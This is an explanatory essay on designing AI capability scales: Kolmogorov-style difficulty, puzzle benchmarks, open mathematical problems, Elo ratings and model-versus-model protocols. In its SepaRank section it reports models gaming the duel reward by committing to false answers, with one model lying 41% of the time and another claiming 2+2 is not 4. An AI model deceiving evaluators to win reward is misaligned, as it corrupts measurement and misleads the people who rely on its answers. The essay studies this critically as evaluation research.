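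The estimated Kt values are also only upper limits, which matters more for a scale without a ceiling. The software runs just a few candidate prompts per item and may miss one that takes fewer bits. For one item that uses reversed month names, the best hint it found was "Month names reversed", at 39.5 bits. It never ran "Months reversed", which takes 38.0 bits and would probably have worked too.

Here the error is tiny, but it can be much larger near the top of the scale. Two of the ten hardest items, at 237 and 242 bits, have descriptions that spell out whole lists, such as the days of the week and the building materials of the three little pigs. The six strongest models have learned these lists, and solved the two items in 78% and 61% of attempts. A longer search lowered both bit estimates.

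Hernández-Orallo points out that the other eight items above 190 bits really are hard, with success rates of at most 19% across all models. He also notes that an incomplete search can only make an estimate too high, but an overestimate still inflates the measured ability of any model that solves the item. Here the models' successes helped reveal which items were overestimated, but there will be no such evidence for new items that every model fails.

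### Changing the reference machine

If the scale has a true zero, switching to another reference machine should only change the unit, multiplying all abilities by the same factor, as when we convert kelvins to degrees Rankine. Hernández-Orallo found roughly this. Switching from Qwen3-14B to the weaker Qwen3-8B, which needs longer descriptions, multiplies the abilities by about 1.46. Switching to Phi-4-reasoning hardly changes them on the whole. The correlations between machines are at least 0.985. When he fitted straight lines to the pairs of abilities, the intercepts were within 7 bits of zero, and forcing the lines through zero hardly worsened the fit.

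The two weakest models strengthen this result, because their abilities are close to zero under every machine and pull the lines towards zero. Without them, the correlations drop to between 0.94 and 0.98. The lines could still start at zero, but the uncertainty is greater. The fitted curves also include two artificial perfect scores at 0 bits for every real item. These made little difference, since leaving them out under Qwen3-14B changed no ability by more than 6 bits.

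The factor of 1.46 is less secure than the correlations suggest, because Qwen3-8B certified no item harder than 190 bits. The strongest models still solved most of its hardest items, so their curves had not yet dropped to 50%. Extrapolating from the published curves gives GPT-5.6 Sol an ability of about 239 bits under Qwen3-8B, and five other models abilities of about 190 bits or more. Much of the evidence for a constant factor therefore depends on extrapolation. The factor also varies under Phi-4-reasoning, where Haiku's ability is about 0.9 times its value under Qwen3-14B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's is about 1.3 times.

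Even perfect proportionality wouldn't show that the steps on the scale are equal. If we squared every difficulty under both machines, the abilities would also be squared and would still be proportional, with a factor of 1.46², or about 2.1. The comparison can therefore test whether the machines share a zero, but not whether the step from 50 to 60 bits is as large as the one from 150 to 160.

The scale's steps are equal only in theory, on the basis that each extra bit doubles the search. The examinees do something very different from this search. Over about 30 bits, GPT-5.6 Sol's odds of success halve, while a search guided only by the reference machine's probabilities would become a billion times longer. An ability of 160 bits would correspond to about 10<sup>48</sup> steps of such a search, more than any computer could carry out, so strong models must skip nearly all of it. Hernández-Orallo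 presents the comparison of machines only as an empirical check, and suggests testing the scale further against the computing power used to train and run models.

### The ceiling of the reference machine

A certified item must have a rule that the reference machine can carry out, so the scale extends only as far as that machine's abilities allow. Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning stop near 190 bits. All ten items above that point come from Qwen3-14B, and no second machine confirms their difficulty. If a future model solved everything up to 380 bits, evaluators would have to find harder items that Qwen3-14B can still process or switch to a stronger machine. Hernández-Orallo expects to need a "staircase" of reference machines, each covering a different part of the range.

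The stairs would then have to share a unit. A single conversion factor can't reliably convert individual items. The item with reversed month names takes 50 bits under Qwen3-14B, 114 under Qwen3-8B and 128 under Phi-4-reasoning, because only Qwen3-14B could continue it from a three-word hint. The factor of 1.46 is instead based on the abilities of twelve examinees. If evaluators link new machines to old ones this way, a new system's measured ability will depend partly on which models they used for the conversion. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same weakness when it links old benchmarks to new ones.

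Hernández-Orallo also tried using each item's lowest value across the three machines, which removes some of the gaps in each machine's knowledge. This covers 62 items and again gives a correlation of −0.79, but it can't change the values at the top, because only one machine has values there.

Fixing the reference machine keeps the scale absolute, but it also makes the difficulty values depend partly on that model. When Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning took 28 items that both had certified, each machine's own difficulty values predicted its successes better than the other's did. The correlations differed by 0.18 for Qwen3-14B and 0.07 for Phi-4-reasoning. For the twelve ordinary examinees, the two sets of values predicted success about equally well. Hernández-Orallo therefore leaves reference machines out of the ranking.

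He included Gemini 3.6 Flash as an examinee, although it also wrote the items and marked the answers. It scored 12 bits above the score predicted from its Epoch index, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no part in making the test, scored 11 bits above its own prediction. Favouritism in the marking is unlikely to explain much, because a mechanical comparison of the answers found that Gemini had wrongly accepted at most three per model and wrongly rejected none. Such a comparison could replace the judge, so the scoring needs neither a person nor a strong AI.

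The bit values also reflect human culture, because Qwen3-14B learned from human text which phrases are common. Hernández-Orallo considers this an advantage over an arbitrary minimal computer, but notes that the items are in English and lean towards Western culture. They include nursery rhymes, British peers and American states. Other models could supply the items and bit values for another language, though this would change the reference machine again.

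The test also consists entirely of series, so it is still open to Legg and Hutter's objection that the examinee of the original C-test never has to choose actions and deal with their consequences. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step, with difficulty based on the descriptive complexity of a solution instead of the game. Unlike a series, a game often has many good solutions, so the check for rival solutions would have to change.

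Outsiders could check many of these doubts cheaply. He estimates that building a new set of 100 valid items with three reference machines takes about 130 hours on one graphics card and about $140 in calls to Gemini, not counting the cost of testing the examinees. He has released the code and data, but no independent replication seems to have appeared.

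## Problems that can be made harder without limit, and scores with no maximum

C-test ONE can't certify an item unless its reference machine can work out the answer from the rule. For some problems, though, the examiner doesn't need an answer in advance, because a computer can check any proposed one. One example is finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a square grid with 668 rows and 668 columns in which every cell contains +1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. There are 2<sup>446,224</sup> ways to fill a grid of that size with +1s and −1s, and at the start of 2026 nobody knew one that met the condition. But checking a given grid takes about 150 million multiplications, which a computer can do in under a second.

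Epoch AI included this task in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. In August 2026, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and the AI model Claude. The program can check their solution regardless of how they found it.

Examiners can also generate such problems on demand. For example, they can pick fifty large numbers, secretly choose some of them, and give the examinee all fifty numbers and the total of the chosen ones. The examinee has to find a selection with that total. There are about 10<sup>15</sup> possible selections, but checking one only requires adding it up, and the secret choice guarantees that an answer exists. This puzzle is *NP-complete*, which means that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, and that a fast method of solving it would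 yield a fast method for every other problem whose answers are quick to check.

### Puzzles with a size setting

Some problems can always be made harder by making them larger, for example by adding more numbers to a list. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (2025) presents NPPC, a benchmark that generates items from 25 NP-complete problems at any chosen size. At the most extreme settings, every model tested solved fewer than 10% of the items. DeepSeek-R1 did best, leading on 7 of 12 problems. Models relied on wrong assumptions, made calculation errors or repeated the same reasoning.

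In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) cover a wider range of subjects, with over 100 programs that generate and check problems in algebra, geometry, logic, games and other areas. They report that the leading models of the time struggled with the harder settings. They also offer the programs for training, so Chollet's objection to measuring skill alone applies to these problems too.

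The size setting is a rough guide to difficulty. In the puzzle with fifty numbers, a solver can split the list in half, calculate the roughly 34 million possible totals of each half and look for two that add up to the target. This takes a few billion steps, compared with 10<sup>15</sup> for trying every selection. If every number is below 1,000, no total can exceed 50,000, so a program can go down the list and record which totals it can reach, in about 2.5 million steps. The spacing of the scale also depends on the method. Adding one number doubles the work of trying every selection, but it takes two more numbers to double the work of splitting the list.

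Examiners could define difficulty as the work the best possible method needs, but proving such a minimum is extremely hard. For general circuits of logic gates, the minimums proven for comparable problems had grown only in proportion to the size of the input, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. An OpenAI preprint of November 2026 seems to prove a slightly higher minimum for checking whether a list has duplicates, but specialists have yet to confirm it.

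Computer scientists rely on conjectures in place of proofs. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly, each additional variable multiplies the worst-case solving time of one standard NP-complete problem by at least some fixed factor above 1. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its AI had disproved this. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that independent review is still under way and that a disproof would not supply a practical shortcut for every hard problem. If the disproof is correct, however, the largest puzzles of this kind need less work than researchers had assumed. As with Kt, the best known method gives only an upper limit on an item's difficulty.

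### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest of *n* disks, the player must first move the other *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then move them all again to put them back on top of it. Each additional disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks need at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks.

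In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to write out all the moves. The models' performance began to collapse at 7 and 8 disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) recounts that the models also wrote less on the largest puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues attributed this to a limit on the models' ability to reason.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes the failures to the answer format. It reports a preliminary test in which several of the same models were asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models were right nearly every time and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Writing out all 32,767 moves at ten tokens each would have taken about 330,000 tokens, more than these models could produce in one answer.

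Output limits can't explain the collapse at 8 disks, where the same calculation gives about 2,600 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 with 8 disks and within the first 100 moves with 10. But the collapse could happen even if the model reasoned no worse on larger puzzles. The table shows how often a model would finish the puzzle if it made mistakes at a constant rate, regardless of the number of disks.

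| Disks | Moves | Success with 1 mistake per 100 moves | Success with 1 mistake per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

A mistake rate of 1% would be enough to cause a collapse at about the size that Shojaee and colleagues observed. Cutting that rate tenfold raises the model's 50% point from about 6 disks to about 9, and the next tenfold cut adds another three. This scale has no top and its steps have a clear meaning, but it mostly measures how reliably a model carries out a known procedure. By contrast, an extra disk adds only about one bit of Levin complexity, because the program stays the same and its running time doubles.

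The success with programs isn't strong evidence of reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks and the models had probably seen the solution many times. But the dispute does establish that a puzzle with a longer solution isn't necessarily harder. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* contrasts the Tower of Hanoi with Blocks World, a puzzle about restacking blocks. Blocks World has much shorter solutions, but the player has many possible moves at each step, and finding the shortest solution is computationally hard.

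*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* notes that some of the other puzzles in the original experiment had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three, this is impossible for six or more pairs, so a system that correctly gave up would have been marked as failing. Making a puzzle larger can therefore make it unsolvable, which examiners avoid by building each puzzle around a hidden solution.

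### Scores without a set maximum

Evaluators can also keep the task the same and use a score with no set maximum. In AlgoTune, a benchmark from 2025, models write faster versions of existing programs and are scored by the speed-up. A program that runs 20 times as fast as the original gets twice the score of one that runs 10 times as fast.

Mathematics may still limit how much a calculation can be sped up. The school method for multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications. The result has a million entries, and the known lower limit on the work was of the same order, which left room for a speed-up of about 1,000 times. The technology site iXBT reports in *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) that OpenAI published a claimed proof of a stricter limit in November 2026. If the proof is correct,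 multiplying matrices with *n* rows and columns needs at least *n*<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions. That is about 2.8 million here, so the speed-up in these operations can't exceed about 360 times. Independent experts have not yet confirmed the proof, and the computer-checked version covers only methods without division.

For most programs, nobody knows the largest possible speed-up. If the best models' speed-ups stop rising at 50x, evaluators can't tell whether the models have stopped improving or the program can't run any faster. With a percentage score, evaluators can at least see how close a model is to 100.

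Units aren't comparable between tasks, either. Doubling the speed of a carelessly written program may take a minute, while doubling the speed of one that experts have tuned for decades might be a major discovery. Combining tasks makes this worse, because the ranking can depend on which average is used, and nothing in the tasks determines which is right. Suppose one system speeds up one of ten programs a hundredfold and leaves the others unchanged, while a second system doubles the speed of all ten. The arithmetic mean puts the first system far ahead, at 10.9 against 2. The geometric mean, which multiplies the speed-ups and takes the tenth root, puts it behind, at 1.6 against 2.

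Money looks like a more universal unit. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models run a simulated vending machine. Each step is simple, but models often perform worse over long periods, and the test is meant to measure this weakness. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several successors, including a version that simulates a year, a supermarket, and up to four online shops that share a warehouse. Most of these score models by financial result.

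But a simulation has a limited number of customers. If a machine can sell at most 100 drinks a day at a profit of $1.50 each, no model can earn more than $54,750 a year with it. A dollar earned there also doesn't represent the same ability as a dollar earned in the simulated supermarket, where sales are larger. Zero profit doesn't mean zero ability, since a model that does nothing may do better than one that buys stock nobody wants. *AutoVend* also points out that it's hard to tell from the final result why a model succeeded or failed. For this reason, some newer evaluations also track progress during the task or trace gains and losses to particular decisions.

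Within a single task, these scores are absolute, because a speed-up or a profit doesn't depend on which other systems took the test. One exception is the "Arena" version of Vending-Bench, where several models run competing vending machines, so each model's profit depends on its rivals.

Mathematical records are another kind of open-ended score. FrontierMath: Open Problems includes tasks such as finding a curve with more rational points than any known one. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, such a problem counts as solved once someone beats the original record. Epoch AI plans to keep testing models against the new record without counting the results. The old record had withstood serious attempts to break it, but the new one may be only weeks old, so beating it by the same margin could be a much smaller achievement.

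### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI often can't know whether an unsolved problem has a solution when it builds a program to check answers. The program can confirm that a proposed object has the required properties, but it can't show that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% and hopefully less than 40% of its open problems are unsolvable in this form. A perfect system might therefore score anywhere from 60% to 90%, and nobody could tell that it had reached the maximum. Epoch AI publishes no percentage scores for this set and retires each problem once someone solves it.

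The checks can miss correct answers or accept answers that don't solve the problem. Epoch AI removed two problems because the programs that checked them might have missed correct solutions. HorizonMath, a similar benchmark, accepts a formula if it matches a number calculated to high precision. A system could write down that number instead of finding a formula, so the benchmark needs a language model to reject such answers.

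Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* instead requires a model to give a complete proof or disproof, in a formal language called Lean, for each of the 68 unsolved problems mentioned earlier. A problem can therefore be solved even if its conjecture is false, unless the conjecture can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms. Bloom, who runs a website on the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose those he considered especially interesting and difficult.

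Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computation and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the other four models resolved none. The test has a floor, since it can't distinguish between the four models that scored zero. Even the difference between two successes and none is small. Two successes are statistically consistent with a true success rate from 0.4% to 10%, and no successes with any rate up to 5%.

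The score also depends on prices. Adamczewski and Bloom first measured GPT-6 Astra's spending at another model's prices, which turned out to be about half its own, so each attempt ran with nearly twice the intended budget. In that run the model disproved a third conjecture, but they didn't count it because it actually cost $405, which was over the budget. The same disproof would have counted if OpenAI had charged half as much, so a developer could raise a model's score by cutting its price.

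Further attempts, most with larger budgets or different settings, raised the total resolved to five of the 68, for more than $220,000 of computation. GPT-6 Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts, for $47 to $271, and two others in only one attempt out of three. On 56 of the remaining conjectures, all 172 attempts failed. The costs give a rough order of difficulty for the solved problems, but they come from a single model. As in IRT, failures on the unsolved problems set no upper limit on their difficulty.

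Other clues to a problem's difficulty, such as its age, don't help much. One of the five resolved conjectures dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. But the mathematician Terence Tao warns in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* that the difficulty of these problems varies by several orders of magnitude, and that a problem may have stayed open for 50 years because hardly anyone tried it. Erdős's prizes reflected how hard or important he thought a problem was, so they again rely on a human judge. The success rate also depends heavily on which problems are selected. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tried a less selective set and resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problem statements, but 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences.

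Experts may also change their minds after seeing a solution. The first problem that AI solved in FrontierMath: Open Problems came from the mathematician Will Brian, who had tried it several times. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes it as "moderately interesting", the lowest of four grades. Epoch AI later removed the problem because, in hindsight, it didn't merit even that grade. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that nobody can know in advance which problems require new theory.

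### Later solutions and the human part of the work

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. That release doesn't count as a benchmark result because it had no fixed budget, but it suggests that a quarter of the conjectures could be solved with someone's methods within two months.

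Once the solutions are public, future models may learn them in training. Epoch AI's remedy is to leave out every conjecture solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. But both conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved in the official run are among the 17. On the other 51, it scored zero in that run, as did the four weaker models. The remedy keeps the test fair to new models but removes the only items on which the old models' scores differed. As with the ECI, putting old and new models on the same scale would require other items that both can partly solve.

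A computer checks the proofs, but people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Epoch AI took the statements of 50 conjectures from an existing library. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. One problem that Tsoukalas and colleagues attempted mentions the "density" of a set without specifying which kind. Their system disproved one reading and proved another, while a third remains open. A related issue arose with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem.

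Requiring Lean also tests a second skill, which is formalizing the argument. When an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, its argument took 18 pages. Epoch AI reports that the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. A model may therefore find a correct argument and still fail the test. The First Proof project avoids this problem by accepting ordinary written proofs, but it needed thirty expert referees to grade 39 submissions, and someone would have to repeat that work for every new system.

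### Which requirements each design meets

| Requirement | Puzzles with a size setting | Scores without a set maximum | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty without a population | Partly: size is known in advance, but may not match difficulty | Not needed within one task, since the result is itself the measure | No |
| Stable unit and zero | Only within one puzzle family, and only if equal steps in size mean equal steps in difficulty | A stable unit within one task, but often no meaningful zero | No |
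| Valid items above the best system | Yes, if each item has a guaranteed solution | Until a system reaches the optimum, which may be unknown | Yes, but some may be unsolvable and each loses value once solved |
| Scoring without a human judge | Yes | Yes | Yes, once people have checked the statement or the checking program |

NP-complete puzzles with hidden solutions come closest to meeting all four requirements, but they are almost as narrow as the multiplication test described at the beginning. For a broader measure, evaluators would have to combine scores measured in disks, speed-ups, dollars and proofs. They could do this by ranking the systems on each task or by fitting a common scale with IRT, but either method would make the result population-referenced again.

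## Rating systems against each other instead of against a fixed scale

Some researchers would give up on a fixed scale and measure each system only relative to a population of others. Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, argue that people who test systems more capable than themselves may not know which tasks are both hard and checkable. They call this difficulty "inherent to absolute-scale evaluation" and propose that models write questions for one another, so that evaluators only have to compare the results. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) cites two analyses for a similar argument, that hard answer keys become too expensive or impossible to produce once models are better than the people who write them.

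### Turning comparisons into ratings

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published his law of comparative judgement, which recovers a hidden scale from repeated comparisons of pairs, so nobody has to give any single object a number. If people nearly always pick the same one of two weights as the heavier, the weights must feel far apart, whereas a roughly even split means they must feel almost the same.

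The Elo system, best known from chess, does this for contests. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each win half their games. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. A draw usually counts as half a win.

Apart from its units, the Elo model is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *MathDuels* that it is also mathematically identical to the Rasch model if we treat each attempt at an item as a match between the examinee and the item. One unit of ability in the Rasch model equals about 174 Elo points.

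Suppose A beats B with odds of 10 to 1, and B beats C, C beats D and D beats E with the same odds. A is then 1,600 Elo points above E, which implies that A would beat E with odds of 10,000 to 1. Nobody has observed these odds, because A and E would have to play tens of thousands of games to confirm them.

Published ratings of AI models contain gaps of this size. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) rated 18 models from duels in which two models set puzzles for each other. OpenAI's GPT-4o came last with 135 points and GPT-5.4 came first with 1,746, so the formula gives GPT-5.4 odds of more than 10,000 to 1 of beating GPT-4o. The two models met in only six duels. Even six wins out of six would be consistent with a true win rate of 61%, so nearly all of the evidence for the gap comes from duels involving the models rated between them.

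The calculation also assumes that odds multiply from one step to the next. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games often violate this assumption, even when the order of the players is clear. For example, A might beat B 10 to 1 and B might beat C 10 to 1, but A might beat C only 15 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. The ranking would still be right, but the distance from A to C would be less than the distances from A to B and B to C combined.

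### Why chess engines can be ranked and doctors often can't

Direct contests can rank players that no human can judge. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines someone in 1970 who wants to track the progress of chess programs. Grandmasters could have graded the programs' moves, and this would have worked for decades. It would have begun to fail in the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters play don't always win. Ten years later, every engine was better than the best humans, and the grades would have been meaningless.

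Chess programmers avoided this problem by having engines play one another. The rules determine the winner, so nobody needs to understand why a move is good. A grandmaster who loses to an engine may not be able to tell how much stronger it is, but its results against other engines show this. Manheim says such results show that engines took about a decade after Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s chess computer, to pull far ahead of the best humans.

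Most work, unlike chess, has no rules that decide who won. If an AI system finds a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one, evaluators who use doctors' labels will count it as a mistake. The patient's later diagnosis could prove the system right, but only if someone goes back to check. Treatment recommendations are even harder to evaluate, because if doctors wrongly reject a drug the system recommends, they never see that it would have worked better. Even objective outcomes can hide large differences in ability. Self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, but they have to obey the speed limit, so we don't know whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

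Manheim's examples are also a problem for purely relative measurement. If two systems disagree about a scan, comparing them doesn't show which one is right.

### Models that set each other's questions

People in a field without contests can compete by setting each other problems. In 1535 the mathematicians Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each set the other thirty problems. Tartaglia, who had found a general method for solving cubic equations, solved all of Fior's problems, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

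In The Token Games, a puzzle is a short program that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. The model that sets the puzzle must supply an answer that the program accepts, and scores a point if its opponent can't find one. A tournament of 918 duels cost about $2,400, and the resulting ratings had rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.84 with five ordinary benchmarks.

Henniger and Poesia write that such duels can't be saturated, because a stronger model can always set harder puzzles. But GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 already solved 99% and 98% of the valid puzzles they received, so the difference between them came almost entirely from setting puzzles. GPT-5.4 won 60% of the rounds in which it set the puzzle, compared with 38% for GPT-5.5. It finished 301 points ahead, although GPT-5.5 scores higher on four of the five ordinary benchmarks.

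MathDuels gives better evidence that the questions get harder as models improve. Xu and colleagues had 19 models write 30 mathematics problems each, and 39% of the valid problems were solved by every other model. At least one of the three previously strongest solvers failed on 27.6% of the two newest models' problems, compared with 8.0% of the other models' problems.

Han and colleagues object that a model can win such duels without being clever. It could ask, "What number am I thinking of?" or multiply two large primes and ask for the factors. The factoring problem is fair on a fixed test, where every examinee faces the same task, but in a duel it gives the proposer an advantage unrelated to ability. Using only checkable problems avoids such tricks but leaves out most open-ended reasoning.

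Evaluators could use another model as a judge, but Han and colleagues argue in *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, a summary of their own work, that judges must be at least as capable as the systems they judge. An experiment in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) illustrates the danger. The judge, a language model, first solved a task itself and then scored candidate solutions against its own over several rounds. In one run where the judge's solution was wrong, the candidate solutions settled at a true score of 0.667, the same as the judge's solution, but the judge reported a score of 0.99.

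In mathematics, however, a much weaker judge can be good enough. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had eight models write 352 questions, answer one another's and look for specific errors in the answers, such as a false step or a counterexample. The judge only had to decide whether an alleged error was real. Replacing the human judges with the old model GPT-3.5, or with any of the others, hardly changed the rankings, with rank correlations of at least 0.98.

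This method accepts any answer in which no critic finds a provable error, so it misses any error that all the critics miss. When it accepted two answers to the same question, GPT-5.4 judged that they contradicted each other in 4% of cases, which means at least one was wrong. Marro and colleagues also limit their claim to fields where someone can point to an error and a judge can check it without understanding the whole answer.

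### How SepaRank works

SepaRank, the protocol that Han and colleagues propose, does without a judge. The models take turns as proposer, and each turn has four steps:

1. The proposer asks a question with two possible answers, such as yes and no, and commits to one of them.
2. Several other models, the solvers, each state how probable they think it is that the committed answer is yes.
3. The proposer earns more the further apart these probabilities are. According to the newsletter arxiviq, its reward is four times their variance, which keeps it between 0 and 1.
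4. Each solver receives a penalty called Brier loss, the squared difference between its stated probability and the committed answer, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0.

Suppose three solvers give yes a probability of 90% and two give it 10%. The proposer earns 0.61. If the proposer committed to yes, the first three solvers lose 0.01 each and the other two lose 0.81 each. A solver that always answers 50% loses 0.25 per question, so a solver that doesn't know the answer does better on average by answering 50% than by guessing confidently.

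These rules are meant to stop a proposer from scoring with questions about private information. If the question is whether a number the proposer has secretly picked is even, sensible solvers all answer 50%, so the probabilities have no spread and the proposer scores nothing. The same happens with a question about the factors of a huge number that only the proposer can factor.

Proposers can still inflate small differences between solvers by bundling questions. Suppose one solver assigns a probability of 99% to each of fifty unrelated statements and another assigns 95%. If the proposer asks whether all fifty are true, the first should answer about 61% and the second about 8%. Han and colleagues think such questions may be legitimate, because answering every part can require more reasoning or knowledge. But a long question may also be mistaken for a difficult one, as with Zhou and colleagues'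 bundles of additions.

Proposers might also write only questions that separate weak models from strong ones. To discourage this, SepaRank picks solvers with good results more and more often, which rewards questions that separate the best models from one another.

### What the first trial found

Han and colleagues tried SepaRank on 11 models from five companies. In one version the proposer wrote a Python program that returned 0 or 1, and in the other it asked a question in ordinary language. Each version had ten games of 20 rounds, with five solvers per question. To save money, the researchers ran each model with as little reasoning as its settings allowed.

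GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 came first and second in both versions, and GPT-4o mini came last. GPT-4o mini's probability was on the wrong side of 50% in 40% of cases, and its average loss of 0.388 was worse than the loss from always giving 50%. The two versions ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.93 according to arxiviq. SepaRank's ranking also had a correlation of 0.94 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks. Its correlations with single benchmarks ranged from 0.95 for WinoGrande to 0.61 for GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, with 0.70 for AIME, a mathematics competition.

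With only eleven models, a correlation of 0.70 is statistically consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, and Han and colleagues warn that their results have wide confidence intervals. The correlations also only show that SepaRank works where human-written tests still work, not that it would rank superhuman systems correctly. The published sample questions are far from superhuman and include whether France shares a land border with Brazil and whether "strawberry" contains exactly three r's.

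In the Python version, 87% of the proposers' commitments matched what the program returned. The most worrying finding is that the false ones earned 2.4 times as much proposer reward as the honest ones, perhaps because some solvers worked out the program's result while others expected a lie. GPT-5.5, the winner, was the least honest proposer, and arxiviq reports that it committed to a false answer 41% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 was honest in 97.5% of its commitments and often explained its programs in comments, which helped the solvers agree. It had the third-lowest loss as a solver but finished fifth overall.

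A model can therefore gain points by lying, and solvers have to guess what the proposer will claim instead of what is true. In a separate test with more reasoning, one model asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no" as the correct answer. Qwen 3.7-Max treated this proposer as unpredictable and answered 50% to its later question. This may be good strategy, but a test of mathematical ability shouldn't reward a solver for being unsure about simple facts.

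Evaluators could fix this in the Python version by running each program and scoring solvers against its actual result. They have no similar fix for open-ended questions, which are the main reason for doing without a judge. According to arxiviq, models also copied successful questions in the ordinary-language version, and the share of duplicates rose from 3% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five.

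### What relative ratings give up

Like abilities estimated with IRT, relative ratings have no true zero. Henniger and Poesia set Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1,000 points because its name came first in the alphabet, and Xu and colleagues set a version of Grok to 1,500.

In SepaRank, even what a score means depends on which models are included. SepaRank standardises each round's results, so the average score across all models is zero. In the Python version, GPT-4o mini finished with −6.9, so the other ten models' scores add up to +6.9. If GPT-4o mini were removed, those ten scores would add up to zero, and their average would fall by about 0.7 points even though none of the models had become worse. If every model improved equally, the scores might not change.

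Elo ratings are more stable in theory because, as in the Rasch model, the distance between two players doesn't depend on the other players as long as the formula holds. But the formula fails when results form a cycle. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and C beats A 75% of the time, as might happen if each player's style works well against one opponent. If all pairs play equally often, all three get the same rating, and the formula gives each player a 50% chance in every game. If A and C never play, A's rating ends up 382 points above C's, and the formula gives A a 90% chance of beating C instead of the true 25%.

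Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove in general that ratings depend on who plays whom when cycles are possible, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) uses artificial data modelled on realistic comparisons of language models and finds cases where such violations of transitivity could affect the final ranking.

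Ratings also don't show which tasks a system can do. GPT-5.4's 1,746 points predict how often it beats other models at puzzle duels, but not whether it can finish a particular programming job or has passed a danger threshold. Each rating also combines different skills. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 solved 89% of valid puzzles and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88%, but GPT-5.5 was rated 598 points lower because it won far fewer of the rounds where it set the puzzle. The Rasch model in MathDuels can predict success on individual problems, but only after several models have tried them.

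### Can a weaker examiner refute the argument?

Han and colleagues argue that an examiner weaker than the examinee may not know the right answer to a question, and may also not know how hard the question is.

C-test ONE contradicts the first claim, at least for letter and word series, because its weak reference machine certified answers that much stronger models missed. Puzzles with a hidden solution are also counterexamples. The difficulty Han and colleagues describe is real when test writers have to solve the questions themselves, but an absolute scale doesn't require that.

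The answer to the second claim is weaker, because C-test ONE's difficulty values predicted success but are only upper limits, and some of the highest were clearly too high. The examiner also can't be arbitrarily weak. Hernández-Orallo found that the smaller Qwen3-8B distinguished more finely between easy items but couldn't assign a value to many of the hard ones.

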